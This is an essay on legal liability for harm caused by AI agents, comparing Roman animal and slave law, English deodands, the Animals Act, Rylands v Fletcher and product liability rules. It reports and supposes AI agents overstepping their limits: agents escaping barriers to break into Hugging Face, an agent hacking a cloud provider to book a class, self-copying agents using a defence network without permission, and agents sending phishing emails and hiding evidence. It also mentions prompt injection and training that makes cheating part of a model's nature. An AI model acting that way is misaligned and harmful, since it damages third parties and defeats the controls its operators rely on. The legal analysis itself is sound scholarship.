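
Under a rule that dates from Rome's earliest code, of about 450 BC, the owner of a four-footed animal that did damage had to pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim. (A master had the same choice when his slave did wrong.) The victim's claim was called the *actio de pauperie*. Its details survive in Book 9 of the Digest, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The jurist Ulpian explains there that *pauperies* is damage without a legal wrong, because an animal has no reason and so cannot commit one. The Romans did not conclude from this that the victim should bear the loss. The law now treats AI agents, like animals, as unable to commit a legal wrong.

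The owner was liable only if the animal had acted against its nature. He was liable if his horse kicked someone who was only stroking it, but if it kicked because someone had hurt it, the victim had to sue that person instead. "Nature" seems to mean the behaviour people expect of a tame animal of that kind, though scholars have long argued about the phrase. South African courts still apply the rule. In *Van Meyeren v Cloete* (2020), three dogs mauled a passer-by so badly that he lost an arm, and their owner had to pay even though he said an intruder had broken his gate.

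The Roman treatment of provocation applies quite well to AI agents. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it follows them, which is called prompt injection. Ulpian would presumably have had the victim sue the attacker, although the attacker may be impossible to find.

The test of nature is harder to apply to an AI agent. If training makes cheating part of a model's nature, as it may have done with OpenAI's research model, the owner would escape liability because of bad training. Handing over the agent would not work well either. An owner who could hand over an animal instead of paying damages never had to lose more than the animal was worth, and the victim got something useful, such as an ox that could pull a plough. A single copy of an AI agent may be worth almost nothing, since its owner can start another, while the model behind it may be worth billions.

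### Engines and deodands

In England, an inquest jury could declare that an animal or object had caused a death. It then became a *deodand*, from the Latin for something to be given to God, and its owner forfeited it or its value to the Crown or to someone who held the Crown's right. Kirton-Darling describes a thirteenth-century Londoner, William Bonefaunt, who fell from a stair while drunk. The jury valued the stair at sixpence. In 1272 William le Cupere climbed into a belfry in Bedford after two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury declared the ladder he had used a deodand, although it seems to have had nothing to do with the fall. The local prior had taken the ladder without permission, and Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury was informally punishing the prior for poor safety.

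Unlike the pigs tried in French courts, the ladder was not accused of a crime. Legal writers taught that a deodand had to have moved and so helped to cause the death, but juries also considered carelessness and could adjust the deodand's value accordingly, or take one wheel instead of a whole cart. Owners thus faced a form of liability without fault, though the jury's opinion of their conduct still affected how much they paid.

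Deodands became expensive when railways arrived. According to a law magazine of the time, they rose in 1840 to £500, £800 and then £2,000. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslide in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. The company had put the third-class passengers close to the engine, with heavy goods behind them, and the goods crushed their coaches. Nine people died. The jury set a deodand of £1,000 and attached "great blame" to the company.

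Railway companies sent lawyers to inquests and often persuaded the judges of the Queen's Bench to strike down large awards on technical grounds. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament who had founded the medical journal *The Lancet*, told the Commons about one such case. A jury had imposed £2,000 on a railway after a fatal accident caused by an employee it had kept on despite very serious offences. Wakley had checked with the Attorney General that the decision would stand, but the court threw it out. He decided that the deodand was useless for making companies safer, while railway interests wanted it abolished for their own reasons.

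Lord Campbell objected instead that an injured person could sue for negligence but the claim ended if he died, so a careless company could be better off killing a passenger than maiming him. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that on 11 August 1846 the Commons passed a bill to abolish deodands and another to let families claim for a death. The abolition became law a week later, and the second bill, now called the Fatal Accidents Act, took effect eight days after that.

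One member, Wortley, warned that the poor would lose a cheap and quick remedy, and he was largely right. Families now had to prove negligence and financial loss in an expensive court, and Kirton-Darling reports that judges seldom awarded them anything. The deodand had not been reliable, since the money often did not go to the family and the amount had no fixed relation to the loss. But it had let ordinary people respond to a dangerous new machine without working out which employee had been careless. Z, in Singapore's invented case, has the same problem of proof as the families did after 1846.

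### Wild animals and known vices

English judges had meanwhile developed a rule about keepers, known as *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly". From about the seventeenth century they divided animals into wild and tame. A person who kept a wild animal had to pay for the harm it did, however careful he had been. According to the NSW Law Reform Commission's *Report 8*, the law presumed every wild animal to be dangerous and allowed no evidence to the contrary. The keeper of a tame animal was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal was vicious. The Commission quotes the jurist Glanville Williams, who saw scienter as a rough way to take account of the keeper's moral fault. This is much the same idea as the warning in Exodus. American lawyers joke that every dog gets "one free bite", because the first bite tells the owner that the dog is dangerous.

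The Queen's Bench Division's decision in *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957) shows how strict the rule for wild animals could be. A couple appeared in a funfair booth that the circus's elephants passed on their way to the ring. Their manager brought in a small dog, although the circus had forbidden it. The dog upset one of the elephants, which knocked down the booth and injured the wife. Mr Justice Devlin accepted that this trained Burmese elephant was no more dangerous than a cow. He still held the circus liable because the law classed all elephants as wild, and he ruled that the manager's part in the accident was no defence.

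The UK Parliament's *Animals Act 1971* replaced scienter in England and Wales but kept the basic division. A species is "dangerous" if people in the British Isles do not commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. Keepers of such animals are strictly liable. Under section 2(2), the keeper of any other animal is also liable without fault if three conditions hold:

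1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or any damage it caused was likely to be severe.
2. That likelihood came from characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew of those characteristics.

The second condition caused years of trouble. One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. Lord Nicholls recounts in the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003) that something unknown had terrified three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley, which pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and fled about a mile to the main road. The trial judge found that the fencing was adequate, so the negligence claim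 failed.

The Henleys argued that the Act did not make them liable for normal behaviour, and that frightened horses normally bolt. The opposing argument was that horses do not bolt most of the time, so they bolt only "in particular circumstances", as the Act requires. The Lords accepted this by three votes to two, and Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* notes that the Henleys were therefore liable even though they had not been careless. This reading favoured victims, since most harmful things that animals do are normal in some circumstances. A backbench bill introduced in the Commons in 2008 would have narrowed the rule (Hansard, 2008), but it never became law.

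Lord Nicholls thought there were respectable policies on both sides. People who choose to keep an animal they know can be dangerous could bear the risk, or everyone could put up with the ordinary risks of familiar animals. He said Parliament, not the judges, had to choose. The same choice arises over AI agents, but legislatures have far less experience with them than with animals.

Other countries have different rules. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, makes owners and possessors of wild animals strictly liable for physical harm (section 22). Section 23 extends this to other animals if the owner knows, or has reason to know, of a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for that kind of animal. The Henleys would probably have won under section 23, because bolting is not abnormal in horses. Section 833 of the German Civil Code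 makes keepers pay for injury or property damage without proof of fault, even the first time the animal does harm. But keepers whose domestic animals serve their work or livelihood, such as farmers but not pet owners, can avoid liability by proving that they supervised the animal properly or that the damage would have happened anyway.

Applied to AI, the German exception would favour companies over hobbyists, which seems the wrong way round if the companies run the more powerful agents. But someone like Z would still be better off than under negligence, because the company would have to prove that it was careful, instead of Z having to prove that it was careless. The American sections would help Z little, because Z's losses are mostly financial.

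### Pomeranians, wolves and tigers

Jordi Weinstock, a law lecturer at Harvard, compares AI agents to dogs, foxes and wolves in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). He sorts them by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to someone responsible, which he calls domesticity. He classes Air Canada's chatbot as a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. A military system is a pit bull because it is dangerous but closely tied to someone responsible. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code was a fox, since it was fairly harmless but nobody seemed to control it. An agent that empties a cryptocurrency wallet and has no clear owner is a wolf.

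This usefully separates the size of a harm from the difficulty of finding a defendant. But in law, an animal can be "wild" even when its owner is known, as the circus elephant's was, and a stray dog is still a domestic animal. Under the 1971 Act, the classification depends on how familiar the animal is as well as how dangerous. By that test, an ordinary coding or booking agent resembles a horse, because so many people use one, while an unreleased model with strong hacking skills is closer to a tiger.

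That line could be awkward to apply to the July break-in, where copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model and copies of the public GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same attack. A court that treated the former as tigers and the latter as horses would apply different rules to each.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, calls the division between wild and domesticated animals arbitrary when applied to AI. Engineers train every AI system for some task, so all of them are technically domesticated, but their inner workings are too obscure to show which are safe. She adds that the distinction has little value because both categories usually lead to strict liability. This goes too far, because under scienter the victim of a tame animal's first attack has to prove negligence, while the victim of a tiger does not.

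Lior wants strict liability for AI, and in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* she explains it with the example of an escaped tiger that bites someone. But she objects to basing the rule on the animal analogy and prefers to compare an AI system to an agent working for a principal. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against holding everyone responsible for AI to the same strict standard as lion tamers and people who use dynamite. A rule suited to an agent that can break into servers may be excessive for one that sorts email, and the law's distinction between tigers and horses at least allows for different rules.

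### One free bite for a million copies?

When a dog bites, its owner learns something about that dog but very little about other dogs. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so an incident involving one copy is evidence about all of them. That evidence is not conclusive, because the copies may have different instructions, tools and safeguards. OpenAI's findings after the July break-in show how much the safeguards can matter.

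A court applying something like section 2(2) would have to decide what counts as the species. The Act's definition of "species" includes sub-species and varieties, and the courts seem to treat dog breeds as sub-species, according to a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press. A model such as GPT-5.6 Sol could be the equivalent of a breed, in which case a fault shared by every copy would not make any one copy abnormal. But the claimant could argue that copies of this model break into computers in particular circumstances, for instance when they cannot complete a task in the permitted way.

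After *Mirvahedy*, this would be enough for liability if the keeper knew about the tendency. Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* describes a later case in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that a keeper need not know that the particular horse had misbehaved before, only that horses in general tend to do so at certain times. By the same reasoning, one well-documented incident could give a developer notice about every copy of an agent, at least in similar conditions. The developer would then lose its free bite after the first serious report, instead of getting a new one with each customer.

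Applied to AI agents, the American rule could perversely give owners more protection from strict liability as misconduct spread. Under section 23, the tendency has to be abnormal for the animal's category. If the category is AI agents in general, and many of them break rules to get round obstacles, a claimant would find it harder to show that the behaviour is abnormal. The English rule avoids this problem because it also covers dangerous behaviour that is normal in particular circumstances.

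Knowledge is much less evenly spread among the people around an AI agent. A developer that collects incident reports may know about a fault long before a deployer does, and someone like Alice may never hear of it. Krook suggests adapting the Animals Act so that users count as keepers and are strictly liable for an agent they know to be dangerous, such as one without safeguards. He concedes that a user would not be liable if the agent had never behaved badly before. His proposal would therefore cover reckless users but seldom careful, ordinary ones, and the first victims of a new kind of behaviour would have to claim in negligence. Krook also treats knowledge as a condition of liability for dangerous species, but the Act requires it only for other species.

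### Who is the keeper?

Under the Animals Act, a keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal. There can be several keepers, and one may be liable to another. Krook's choice of the user as keeper does not follow from this definition. Alice neither owns nor possesses the model when she gives a task to an agent that runs on a company's computers. The company running the model is a more natural keeper, and Company Y might be another, depending on how much of the system it controls. Alice is perhaps more like a rider who has hired a horse for an hour. A rider may well count as possessing the horse, but she can see where it is going and pull on the reins, whereas Alice was asleep when her agent started the task.

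Weinstock compares some AI agents to wolves, which have no keeper. He imagines thousands of layers of agents that take orders from one another, with no traceable link to a person. He also worries about agents that keep running after everyone has forgotten why they started, which he compares to stray dogs.

Roman law had a similar gap. If a captive bear escaped, its owner ceased to own it, so a person it later injured could not sue him under the *actio de pauperie*. The Animals Act closes this gap by treating the last keeper as the keeper until someone else takes over. A similar rule for AI agents would cover most stray agents and give people a good reason to switch off agents they no longer need.

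Such a rule helps only if the victim can find out whose agent did the damage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can tell which one approved the plan. The paper argues that the law should ensure that people can trace every AI action to a human. Weinstock suggests a simpler measure, in which websites could turn away any agent that lacks the equivalent of a dog collar naming its owner.

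The English case *Draper v Hodder* (1972) arose after a pack of terriers badly injured a little boy. The scienter claim failed, partly because no one could show which dogs had joined in. The family won in negligence instead, because the owner, an experienced breeder, should have foreseen the danger of letting such a pack run loose. For the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would not matter much which copy did what, because OpenAI was running all of them, but it would matter a great deal if the agents had belonged to a hundred different firms.

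### Animals are not designed

Lior's most basic objection is that people make AI systems for human purposes, while animals have needs and desires of their own, which explains why they are unpredictable. This is partly right, but the difference is smaller than it seems, because people have bred dogs to guard, herd and hunt for thousands of years, and a trained sheepdog follows instructions. Unlike any dog, though, a language model can often in practice understand an order not to break the law and refuse a task because it would break the law, as some of the July agents did, whatever one thinks about its mind.

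This difference does not count against strict liability. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes it as resting on the idea that someone has created a source of danger and can control it. A developer can change a model's training, test it thousands of times and add software that blocks certain actions, while the Henleys could only build a better fence for their horses. If control justifies making keepers pay, the case for making developers pay is at least as strong.

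A more serious difficulty for the comparison is that AI agents are harder to predict than dogs. Alexander and colleagues think the rule for dog owners is fair because an owner should know that a dog can bite and how to prevent it. An AI agent can do harm in many more ways, and nobody has a complete list of them. The scienter rule depends on knowledge of a particular danger, so it is a poor fit for agents that keep finding new ways to do harm. The rule for tigers does not have this problem, since their keepers are liable whether or not they know how dangerous a tiger is.

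The law on animals is least helpful when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Whoever runs a copy possesses it and is the obvious keeper. The developer is more like a breeder, who stops being a puppy's keeper once a buyer takes it home. But a developer shapes a model's behaviour in much more detail than a breeder, who mostly just chooses the parents. Someone harmed by such an agent could use the keeper's rule only against the person running it, who might have no money. A claim against the developer would still require proof that the developer had been careless.

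## Should AI companies pay for harm however careful they were?

Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does, however well they caged it. Judges have applied much the same rule to people who store or use other dangerous things, and legislatures have applied a version of it to companies that sell defective products. Under either rule, Z would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But these rules were made for floods, explosions and faulty goods, and Z's losses are different.

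### A reservoir and a coal mine

In the 1860s John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill in Lancashire. The builders noticed old mine shafts under the site but did not take enough care over them. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working. Rylands and Horrocks had not known about the shafts.

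The defendants in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) still had to pay. The House of Lords approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule, stated in the court below, that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth added that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, so a landowner was not liable for water that collected and ran off in the ordinary course of things.

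Blackburn's words fit the July break-in fairly well. OpenAI kept agents with strong hacking skills behind barriers, and the agents escaped and harmed someone else. Some members of IMDA's working group found the analogy useful, but others were wary of calling agentic AI a dangerous thing.

But English judges have narrowed the rule so much that Hugging Face would probably lose a claim based on it in England. In *Read v J Lyons* (1946), the Lords refused compensation to an inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. In *Cambridge Water* (1994), they decided that the type of damage must be foreseeable, so even under this form of strict liability, AI companies could use their preferred defence that they could not have foreseen the harm. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), they confined the rule to people with rights in land and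 to uses of land that are "extraordinary and unusual". Hugging Face lost data and credentials, which are not rights in land. The rule fits Alice's assistant even less well, because Company Y sold it to use the internet and nobody was trying to keep it in.

The reasoning in *Rylands* is more useful to victims of AI agents than the rule. The builders were the careless ones, but Fletcher did not have to sue them or work out which of them was at fault. He could claim from the people who had created the danger for their own purposes. Z would like to do the same, rather than have to establish what a model developer, a toolmaker and Company Y each did.

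### Weil's case for strict liability

American courts developed a broader rule about dangerous activities, which does not depend on land. Teaching materials from Lewis & Clark Law School reproduce the version in section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. An activity is "abnormally dangerous" if it meets two conditions:

1. It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
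2. It is not in common usage.

Whoever carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results. The standard example is blasting with explosives.

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks courts should treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) in the same way. He argues from a limit of negligence law, which *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates with a car accident. If he runs someone over in his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to be just as narrow with AI companies, checking whether a company did the usual training and testing but not whether it should have built or released the system at all.

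Weil argues that negligence law leaves out the most important decision, which is whether to go ahead at all when nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. A developer could follow every best practice and still release a model that someone uses to shut down a city's power grid. Waiting until safety techniques improve may be the responsible choice, but a company that doesn't wait has not been negligent in the usual sense. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, Weil proposes that courts apply the rule on abnormally dangerous activities to anyone who trains or deploys systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. If courts will not, state legislatures could require them to. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours the rule for AI, because the technology's creators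 admit they do not know what it can do.

### Is frontier AI dangerous enough?

The requirement of "physical harm" would be the biggest obstacle for today's victims. The Restatement defines this as injury to people or damage to land and tangible things. Damage to a waterworks' pumps would qualify, but Z's downtime and its customers' leaked files would not. Z therefore could not recover under section 20, even if a court agreed with everything Weil says about the danger.

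For other victims, the outcome would depend largely on how a court described the activity. "Using AI" is mostly harmless, but running thousands of copies of a model with expert hacking skills, after reducing its tendency to refuse, is closer to blasting. OpenAI found that its ordinary set-up can cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that care removes most of that danger, which supports leaving the matter to negligence law. But section 20 deals with the risk that remains after reasonable care, and a hundredth of a large risk can still be significant when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

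Some courts use an older test from the Restatement (Second), under which judges weigh several factors, including the activity's value to the community. Maine's highest court adopted this test in a case about blasting damage, which Open Casebook reprints. AI companies could argue that their work is valuable to medicine and scientific research, among other fields. The Restatement (Third) dropped this factor, so the same company might be strictly liable in one state but not in another.

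### Can an activity be uncommon if a billion people benefit from it?

More than a billion people now use AI, so it does not seem uncommon. Weil would presumably answer that the relevant activity is training and deploying frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. American courts may still consider that activity common. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that they can treat an activity as common if a large fraction of people do it, as with driving, or if it is "pervasive within the community" even though a single company does it, as with a gas supplier whose pipes run under every street. Courts have at times found even dams, pesticide spraying and firework displays to be common.

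An assistant on a billion phones is widely used, much like the gas supply. OpenAI's July test was closed and used an unreleased research model, so it may be a better candidate for strict liability than anything the company sells.

Shavell thinks the requirement is a mistake. Suppose one person in a town does something so dangerous to the neighbours that strict liability makes sense. If many others take up the same activity, each of them is just as dangerous as the first, and the town suffers far more accidents, yet all of them now escape strict liability. An AI developer could likewise escape by winning customers, without making its model any safer. Shavell traces the requirement to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement, published in 1938, and believes that no other country has it. (The phrase "extraordinary and unusual" in *Transco* does bring English law fairly close.)

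The legal theorist George Fletcher defends treating common activities differently. He thinks strict liability suits one-sided risks, whereas drivers, for example, expose one another to roughly the same danger. Shavell is not persuaded. Even if Fletcher is right, his theory gives frontier developers little defence against strict liability, because Hugging Face was not exposing OpenAI to anything like the risk that OpenAI's test created. The theory might help ordinary users more, once most businesses have agents that occasionally damage one another's systems.

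Weil's argument is therefore stronger as a case for changing the law than as a prediction of how courts will apply section 20. A judge could reject it on the second condition alone.

### Narrower rules for AI wrongdoing

Some opponents think liability is the wrong tool altogether. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI to other technologies that people build on, such as electricity. American law largely protects the providers of such technologies when others misuse them, and the paper warns that any liability regime for frontier AI would probably become strict liability in practice. It is reasonable to worry that developers would have to pay for every fraud a customer commits with a chatbot. That worry has much less force when the customer did nothing wrong and the agent broke into a server on its own, because an agent, unlike electricity,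 can select its target.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would make the same distinction. It covers only AI conduct that would be a tort if a human did it. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The victims could make the model's developer pay without proving that anyone was careless. They would have to show that the conduct would be a tort in a human, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. For torts that require a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind a court would infer from the same conduct in a person, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

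The bill would suit Z better than section 20, because it does not require AI to be uncommon and would treat the hack as the same wrong as if Alice had done it. But victims would have to show that nobody between them and the developer could have foreseen what the agent did, which will become harder as agents' misconduct becomes better known. If Company Y could have foreseen the hack, Z could not use the bill against the developer, and if Y had also taken reasonable precautions, Z could not win a negligence claim against Y either.

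Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. When a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, he would let the claimant put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He borrows this "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. He would also widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury from behaviour that resembles serious human wrongdoing. For Z, these changes would remove the two worst obstacles to a negligence claim.

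A developer could still defend itself by persuading the jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan accepts this defense partly because he thinks negligence better accounts for AI's benefits to people who do not pay for them. Weil would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. They would probably agree that most careless companies should pay, and they disagree mainly about accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

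### Is an AI agent a defective product?

Under product liability, a company pays because something it sold was defective, however careful the company was. The victim still has to show that the product was defective.

The European Union has just rewritten its product liability rules. Directive 2024/2853, which member states must put into their own law, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A model already on sale by then stays under the old rules, although a substantial modification after that date can count as a new product. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the Directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

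A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Among other things, courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, how other products connected to it can be expected to affect it, and whether it can go on learning after its release. They must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to.
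- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. They largely address the complaint by some of IMDA's members that a victim can almost never find the fault inside a model.

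### Does an unintended act prove a defect?

The test for a defect is whether the agent is safe, so an act that nobody intended does not prove that the agent is defective. An agent that books Alice into pottery instead of yoga has made a mistake, but it is not unsafe. An agent could also work exactly as designed and still be defective, for instance if its designers had trained it never to give up.

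Hacking a cloud provider to get a place in a class is a much easier case. People are surely entitled to expect that a booking assistant will not do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves, and a court could well call the hack an obvious malfunction. The Directive's preamble supports this, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Y's warning that its agent might act unexpectedly would not protect Y from liability either, since the preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

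Y's best argument would be that no agent is perfect and that an agent that hacks once in many millions of tasks is as safe as anyone can expect. Courts have not settled whether this argument works for AI. A 2015 ruling on pacemakers by the EU's Court of Justice would help claimants. It held that if a group of products has a potential defect, a court can treat every product in the group as defective without examining each one. Copies of a model are more alike than any two pacemakers, so a tendency that testers find in some copies could count against all of them.

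The Directive leaves companies some defences. A company is not liable for a product that it never placed on the market, so the Directive would not cover the research model that made up most of the July attack. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the limits of product liability in general. A company can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply a necessary one. It can also argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence. This resembles the argument about foreseeability but is stricter, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, and an expert can run an agent thousands of times to see what it does. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody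 supplies it as part of a business.

### Could a hacked company recover?

Z could recover nothing under the Directive, however defective the agent was, because Z is a company and its loss is business income. Only human beings can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm); damage to property that its owner does not use solely for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that is not for professional use. A claim by Hugging Face would fail for the same reasons, even without the defence about unreleased products.

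Z's customers would do little better. The agent exposed their documents without destroying them, and identity thieves then took their money. According to the preamble, neither purely financial loss nor a breach of privacy is enough for liability by itself. A customer could have claimed for family photographs if the agent had wiped them. The EU's rule is fairly generous to consumers whom AI injures, but it hardly covers the harm that AI agents have most visibly done so far.

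A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, might have covered more of that ground. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help individuals and businesses bring ordinary claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's behaviour. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal. Z would still have had to prove fault under it, so the withdrawal hurts claimants in Z's position, but only to a limited extent.

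In the United Kingdom, strict product liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object, according to SCL. Clyde & Co say the Act may cover a smart fridge but probably not a standalone AI system. The same model could therefore be covered in a fridge but not in a web browser, which is hard to defend. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the rules. Extending the Act to software would not alone help Z, because the Act does not cover damage to business property or purely financial loss.

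### American claims and bills

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead so far as it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed.

Florida's case against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, includes two counts of strict liability alongside its negligence claim (Florida Attorney General, 2026). In one, the state alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have used a safer design. In the other, it alleges failure to warn. Both counts concern conversations that allegedly encouraged self-harm and violence or led to addiction, not agents acting on their own. The state does not rely on the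 rule about abnormally dangerous activities. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would still help people whom agents injure later.

American product liability law would be less useful to Z than the words "strict liability" suggest. A court has to ask much the same questions as in a negligence case to decide whether a company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. The law also generally excludes purely financial loss, so Z would have the same difficulty as in Europe.

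Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people bring federal claims against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. As of early December 2026, it was not known to have become law.

### The debate in Singapore

Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI. IMDA's working group advised against widening them without further study, but it debated whether to make the companies behind an agent strictly liable. Members in favour said that victims would get compensation without having to trace a fault through training, system design and deployment. They also said that people might use agents with more confidence if they knew who would pay, and that companies might give their agents narrower jobs and better safeguards.

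Other members feared open-ended liability. Harm from an AI agent may spread widely and unpredictably, unlike damage from dynamite, which is limited to a certain distance, and companies might stay out of some markets as a result. Clyde & Co point to a related problem for insurers: one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some also worried that users would take less care, and that a firm that had invested in testing and guardrails would pay on the same terms as one that had not. The reply was that the careful firm also knew agents were unpredictable when it chose to sell one.

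A careful firm and a careless one would owe the same for the same accident, but the careful firm should have fewer accidents, and a victim could still accuse the careless one of negligence. The worry about open-ended liability is more serious than the complaint about equal treatment, because an insurer cannot easily price a risk that has no known upper limit.

### Caps, high-risk uses and paying first

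The working group considered several compromises. One would confine strict liability to high-risk uses of agents, but that would have excluded the group's own example, because booking a class is a very low-risk use. The danger came from the method the agent chose, which a list of dangerous uses cannot cover. Another compromise would apply strict liability only to sales to consumers. That would include Alice's assistant but not an agent that a company runs for itself, as OpenAI did in July.

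A cap on damages deals more directly with open-ended liability. The group mentioned a cap in money and a limit on the number of steps, or "hops", between the agent and the victim. A one-hop limit might cover Z, whose servers the agent hacked, but not the customers whom identity thieves later robbed. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear power law to propose capped strict liability for critical AI incidents. Only the developer would be liable, which would reduce litigation and keep insurance affordable. The paper adds that a company's liability is limited in practice anyway, since it cannot pay more than it has.

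Weil rejects the nuclear model. He argues that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for making developers take catastrophic risks seriously. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but cannot yet write rules that would do the same for frontier AI. He prefers to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and was still proposing this in a 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The disagreement hardly matters for an incident the size of the July attack, because any plausible cap would probably be far above the loss.

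The most promising compromise for Z is to have one company pay first and divide the cost among the companies later. The developer, the system provider and the deployer could share liability, so that Z could claim from any of them. Because disputes over liability can take a long time, the group also considered naming one company that would compensate the victim at once and then recover what it could from the others. A careful firm could get some of its money back from a careless one, which also answers part of the complaint about equal treatment.

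It is not obvious which company to name. Y is the easiest for Z to find, but it might be a start-up that one large claim would ruin. The model's developer is more likely to have the money, but it may know very little about what Y built. If all the companies were careful, they would need to divide the loss by something other than fault. The group suggested considering how much control each company had, which would probably leave the developer with a large share.

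## What does the Roman law on slaves' wrongs suggest for AI agents?

Roman law allowed people to own other people as slaves. The comparison with AI agents concerns only the rules on what an owner had to pay when a slave did harm or ran up a debt. It does not defend slavery or depend on AI agents being anything like people.

Lawyers look at these rules because a slave, like an AI agent but unlike a horse, could make a bargain as well as do damage. The rules also fall between negligence and full strict liability. A Roman owner often had to pay even if he had done nothing wrong, but usually only up to a limit. The limit did not apply if he had knowingly let the slave do wrong, or if he had put the slave in charge of a business.

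Most of what we know comes from two works. *The Four Commentaries of Gaius*, written for students in about AD 160, sets out the rules. The Digest, translated into English by Scott (1932) as *The Digest or Pandects*, preserves many jurists' opinions on difficult cases.

### Paying for a slave's wrong

If a slave stole or damaged something, the victim brought a "noxal" action against the owner, from the Latin *noxa*, meaning harm. The owner could pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, the same choice he had when his ox did damage. Gaius explains that it would be unjust for a slave's misconduct to cost the owner more than the slave was worth. According to *Delicts by Slaves*, a chapter of W. W. Buckland's book on Roman slavery, the system grew out of private vengeance, and payment began as a way to buy off a victim who wanted revenge on the slave.

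Liability followed the slave. If the owner sold him before the victim sued, the victim sued the new owner, and if the owner freed him, the victim sued the former slave. An owner was liable only if he had the slave in his power, so he did not have to answer for a runaway he could not produce. But an owner who got rid of the slave to avoid the lawsuit was still liable.

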